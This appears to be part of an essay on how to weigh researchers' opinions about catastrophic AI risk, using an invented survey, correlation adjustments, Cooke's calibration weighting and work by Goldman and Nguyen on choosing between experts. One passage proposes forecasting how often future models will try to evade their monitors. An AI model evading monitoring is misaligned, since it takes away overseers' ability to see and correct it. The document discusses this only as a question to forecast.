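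In the weighted count, the engaged researchers' majority of four votes, weighted at 0.62 each, gives 2.48 for concern. The unengaged researchers' majority of 30 votes, weighted at 0.08 each, gives 2.40 for dismissal. The difference of about 0.08 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.08, so the two groups almost cancel out.

Now suppose that *r* is 0.2 within each group and that the groups are independent. The ten engaged researchers then count as about 3.6 independent ones, and the ninety unengaged as about 4.8. Scaling down each group's total in proportion leaves 0.88 for concern and 0.13 for dismissal, a ratio of about 2 to 1 for concern. This is only an approximation, because the formula for correlated experts is for numerical estimates, not yes-or-no votes.

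The table shows what the same 100 votes would imply under other assumptions, and how they would change the official's starting estimate of 20%.

| Accuracy of engaged | Accuracy of unengaged | Correlation within groups | Likelihood ratio | Official's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 52% | 0 | 1.08 to 1 for concern | 21% |
| 65% | 52% | 0.2 | 2 to 1 for concern | 35% |
| 52% | 52% | 0 | 8 to 1 for dismissal | 3% |
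| 52% | 52% | 0.2 | Almost exactly even | 20% |
| 65% | 50% | 0 | 12 to 1 for concern | 75% |
| 65% | 55% | 0 | 35 to 1 for dismissal | 0.7% |

The votes are the same in every row, but the official's estimate ranges from under 1% to 75%. The last two rows differ only in the assumed accuracy of the unengaged, by five percentage points. The assumed accuracies determine the result, and nobody has measured them. Anyone who says that the weighted opinion of researchers favours concern, or dismissal, is therefore mostly reporting their own assumptions about accuracy.

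The split in the votes is some evidence about whether they are correlated. Ninety independent people with 52% accuracy should split about 47 to 43. They would cast 60 or more votes for dismissal less than 1% of the time if the danger is not serious, and even less often if it is. The voters are therefore probably either more accurate than the example assumes or not independent. Greater accuracy could produce such a lopsided vote, but so could a shared reaction to science fiction or a shared suspicion of hype. A near-unanimous vote for concern would be just as ambiguous if the voters had all read the same alarming article.

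Berend and Kontorovich consider the simplest way to estimate experts' real accuracies, which is to ask each expert a number of questions and see how many she gets right. They note that no decision rule is best for every possible set of unknown accuracies. This approach also requires many questions. With 50 questions, a person's score would typically be about seven percentage points away from her true accuracy, which is barely enough precision to tell 65% from 52%. Telling 52% from a coin toss would take about 2,500 questions. The questions would also have to be like the one about catastrophe, and nobody has the answers to those.

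### Ways of counting

Counting everyone equally prevents a survey team from adjusting the weights until it likes the result. The Condorcet jury theorem also offers a well-known argument for it. If 1,001 independent voters are each right 52% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time, and larger groups do better still. But if each voter is right only 48% of the time, the majority is wrong about 90% of the time. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) examines conditions under which a very large majority is almost certain to choose the wrong option. This could happen with researchers whose experience has misled them into overestimating or underestimating the risk. Counting everyone equally therefore means assuming that they are all equally accurate and better than chance.

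Another policy is to drop unengaged researchers entirely. This assumes that they are right exactly half the time, which is hard to defend when they have practical knowledge of what current systems can do. It also leaves only ten people in this example, and if each had tossed a fair coin, at least seven would have chosen concern 17% of the time. Somebody also has to decide who counts as unengaged, and estimates of their share of the field run from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds, so a campaigner could choose whichever cut-off gives the preferred result. Campaigners who drop the unengaged because so many dismiss the risk would also lose 30 of their 37 supporters in this example.

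Weighting by engagement avoids a sharp cut-off, but it assumes that more engaged respondents are more accurate. Larrick and Feiler report only a modest correlation between people's claims to expertise and their later performance. Self-reported engagement is such a claim, and respondents who knew it affected their weight would have a reason to exaggerate. A short quiz would be harder to fake. Respondents could explain the best argument for the side they reject, and people on that side could grade the answers. This would show whether respondents had considered their judgments, but not whether those judgments were correct.

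The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their measured performance instead. Alongside the questions of real interest, the experts answer test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, they give a range that they are, say, 90% sure contains the true value. Experts get more weight if their ranges contain the true value about as often as they should, and if those ranges are narrow. A researcher whose 90% ranges contain the true value on only 12 of 20 test questions, rather than the expected 18 or so, would get little or no weight, however famous she was. The method is also fair to people who answer quickly, because someone whose instant answers score well gets weight even if she has never read a paper on AI safety.

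For catastrophic risk, how useful Cooke's method is depends on the test questions. Benchmark scores would be convenient to ask about, but short-term accuracy had practically no relationship with long-term risk estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. Questions about how often the next model will try to evade its monitors, or how long a company will take to notice an incident, would be more relevant because they would test two steps in the argument for catastrophe. No test question can show who is good at judging whether a failure would be permanent, so the final weights would still depend partly on an untested skill.

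The last policy is to report the groups separately and let readers weight them. In the example, the report would give 7 to 3 for concern among the engaged and 60 to 30 for dismissal among the rest. This requires no assumption about accuracy, and it shows a disagreement that is lost in the combined figure. The survey team should define the groups before seeing the answers and publish results for more than one definition. Readers may still quote only the group they prefer, but others can then check the results that were left out.

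Separate reporting seems the best of these policies while the accuracies are unknown, ideally with a table like the one above showing how much the assumptions matter. The assumptions matter less in the AI Impacts data than in the invented survey. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median of 9% for extinction, and those who had thought little gave 5%. Any weighting of these two groups gives a combined median between those figures, and rewording the question could easily have a larger effect than changing the weights.

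### Do people study the danger because they believe in it?

People who object to discounting unengaged researchers can argue that people rarely spend years studying a danger they consider imaginary, so most of those who study it believed in it from the start, and their agreement is weak evidence that it is real. Astrologers know far more about astrology than astronomers do, but few people would conclude that astronomers' opinions of it should count for less. Larrick and Feiler mention astrology as an example of reasoning that can be consistent, even eloquent, without producing accurate predictions.

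This kind of selection could explain the engaged group's 7 to 3 split in the invented survey, even if nobody learned anything from studying the subject. Concerned researchers would only have to be four times as likely as the others to study it.

Selection effects can grow stronger when people leave the subject. A researcher who reads about AI risk for a year and finds the arguments weak will probably go back to other work. She then won't be on any list of safety researchers, though she knows as much as many people who are. Goldman also says that a whole field can share a bias, and that its members may overstate their evidence to outsiders because they compete for funds and recognition. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this, since the people best able to assess the field's claims would be the ones making them.

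The objection is a good reason not to treat concern among safety researchers as an independent verdict, but a much weaker reason to trust the judgment of unengaged researchers. At most, it shows that engaged researchers are no more accurate than everyone else. Under that assumption, the votes in the table favour dismissal by 8 to 1 if they are all independent, but the evidence is almost exactly even if they have a correlation of 0.2. So even if the objection is entirely right, the official may learn almost nothing from the count.

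Unengaged researchers are also a selected group. Some never looked into the danger because they had already decided it was silly, and some would find it uncomfortable to conclude that their work is harmful. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. Researchers may face similar pressure if their salary depends on building more capable AI or their grant depends on AI being dangerous.

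Astronomers can dismiss astrology quickly because they have well-tested theories of what planets do, and because anyone can compare astrologers' predictions with events. Machine learning researchers have no comparable theory to justify a quick verdict on catastrophic AI risk, whether they dismiss the risk or affirm it.

Survey teams can reduce the problem by defining engagement as reading and thinking about the arguments, regardless of what a person concluded or where they work now. A researcher who studied the arguments for a year and then left would count as engaged. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration would also count, and they typically spent more than twice as many hours on it as the concerned participants. Weighting participants by those hours would favour the sceptics, so discounting unengaged opinions need not favour concern.

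People who changed their minds are also more informative than people who didn't, because their earlier opinion can't explain their present one. This applies both to sceptics who became worried and to worried people who became sceptics. To use this evidence, we would need to know how many people moved in each direction, and we can't learn that from the famous cases.

A final reply is that selection affects how many people believe an argument, but not whether the argument is sound. If an engaged researcher points to a mistake in the claim that "we can turn it off", others can check it without knowing why he entered the field.

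### How an outsider can choose between experts

Most people have to rely on someone else's judgment of AI risk. Goldman asks how a layperson who can't assess a subject herself can reasonably trust one expert over another when they disagree. He suggests she look at their arguments, the opinions of other experts, and the two experts' credentials, signs of bias and past record.

An official who can't check the technical premises of an argument can sometimes still see how well each side answers the other. If one expert answers every point his opponent makes and the opponent answers none of his, the first expert probably knows the subject better. Goldman warns that speed and smoothness are weaker signs, because a skilled debater can learn them without knowing much about the subject. A snap judgment gives the official even less to go on, because hearing only "it's science fiction" or "we are all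 doomed" doesn't show her whether the speaker can answer objections.

Goldman doesn't think the official should simply side with the larger group. He says that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a layperson who knew how each group forms its beliefs would have no reason to trust the creationists more. A smaller group can provide stronger evidence if its members are more reliable or form their views more independently. The official would therefore want to know how ninety researchers came to dismiss or fear the danger before she gave much weight to their number.

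A credential shows that established experts think a person has mastered the fundamentals of their field. For a doctorate in machine learning, those include how to train and test models. Examiners don't test whether candidates can estimate the chance of human extinction, so the degree is a reason to trust a researcher on only some parts of the question.

Goldman thinks a person's past record may be the best guide to their expertise. A prediction that only experts can assess today may be checkable by anyone later. In his example, ordinary people can't work out now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone standing in the street that day will know. An astronomer who repeatedly gets such predictions right has shown her expertise to people who don't understand her methods.

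Predictions about the steps leading to extinction can be checked in this way, though a prediction of extinction itself never can. If someone repeatedly gets the steps right, the official can trust that person somewhat more about those steps, but not yet about extinction.

### Questions without an outside test

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen considers subjects where this method fails altogether. A subject is a cognitive island if outsiders have no test of who is good at it and it has no links to another subject with such a test. He suggests morality and the appreciation of art as likely examples. Aeronautical engineering is not an island, since anyone can see that planes rarely crash. Particle physics is harder for outsiders to judge, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that their reactors work.

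Machine learning passes Nguyen's test easily, because millions of people use its products. The success of those products shows that researchers know how to build them, but it doesn't show that they can estimate the chance of catastrophe, since a company can release a working chatbot without getting that estimate right. Visible results do test some judgments about risk. For example, a company that misjudges how its AI agents behave may have an embarrassing incident. Visible results provide a much weaker test, or none, of judgments about whether governments would react in time and whether people could recover. Catastrophic AI risk is probably what Nguyen calls a "cognitive swamp", a subject that outsiders can check only with great difficulty.

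Nguyen calls a subject an island when people have to use their own judgment of it to decide whom to trust. Nguyen argues that people then cannot agree on how to identify the experts. A sceptic about catastrophic AI risk would count people who have shipped products and ignored the hype as experts, while a worried person would choose those who have spent years on alignment. Neither would accept the other's panel to settle their dispute.

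Mistakes can also reinforce themselves. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who estimate an expert's accuracy by how often they expect to agree with him. A judge who is right only 40% of the time will agree with an expert who is right 80% of the time in 44% of cases, counting those in which both are wrong, but with an expert who is right only 30% of the time in 54% of cases. She will therefore trust the worse expert more, and his support will make her more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can trap honest, careful people. A sceptic who consults only sensible-sounding sceptics could end up in one, and so could someone who consults only people who share his fears.

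Nguyen thinks expert advice can still be useful on an island. People with some understanding of a subject can recognise someone who understands it better, for example an adviser who keeps raising arguments they hadn't thought of but accept after reflection. Machine learning researchers are well placed to do this because they already understand part of the question. But it takes repeated conversations, which a researcher who dismisses or accepts the subject in a sentence never has.

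### What a quick opinion can still show

Quick opinions are good evidence of what practitioners find plausible on first hearing. If most researchers balk at the idea that a trained system would seek power, then people who believe it know that this step in the argument for catastrophic risk needs better support. Sceptics, likewise, need to explain why they reject any step that most researchers accept at once. A survey could collect this information by asking researchers which step seems weakest, instead of asking for a probability of extinction.

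First reactions also affect what people do. Researchers who dismiss a danger are less likely to look for early signs of it, so widespread dismissal could slightly increase the risk if the danger is real. Widespread alarm could lead to useful precautions, or to hasty ones that address the wrong problem. So even if these opinions are no evidence of how AI will behave, they help predict how people will respond to it.

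If many researchers independently sensed that something was wrong with the same step of an argument, that step would deserve more scrutiny. In *false majorities*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that if two-thirds of experts favour a position by intuition, an outsider should give that some weight even if the experts' arguments for it conflict. His reason is that studying a subject presumably improves people's intuitions about it on average. This is reasonable when people get good feedback on the question at issue as they study, but researchers do not get such feedback about catastrophe from years of training models.

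Signatures on open letters should be weighed the same way as quick dismissals. A person can sign in a minute because a colleague asked, because the earliest signers are impressive, or because she has thought about the subject for ten years, and her signature looks the same in each case. The list also doesn't show how many people read the letter and declined, so a reader can't tell whether 1,000 signatures represent most of those who considered signing or a small minority.

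The statement that 1,171 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026 is better evidence than many such lists, because some signatories have a financial stake in the companies whose work they want governments to be able to slow, and people seldom sign against their own interests without some conviction. But the signatories work in a few companies and talk to one another. If the correlation *r* among their opinions were only 0.05, their signatures would carry about as much weight as those of 20 independent people. The same reduction would apply if 1,171 employees had signed a letter calling the danger a fantasy.
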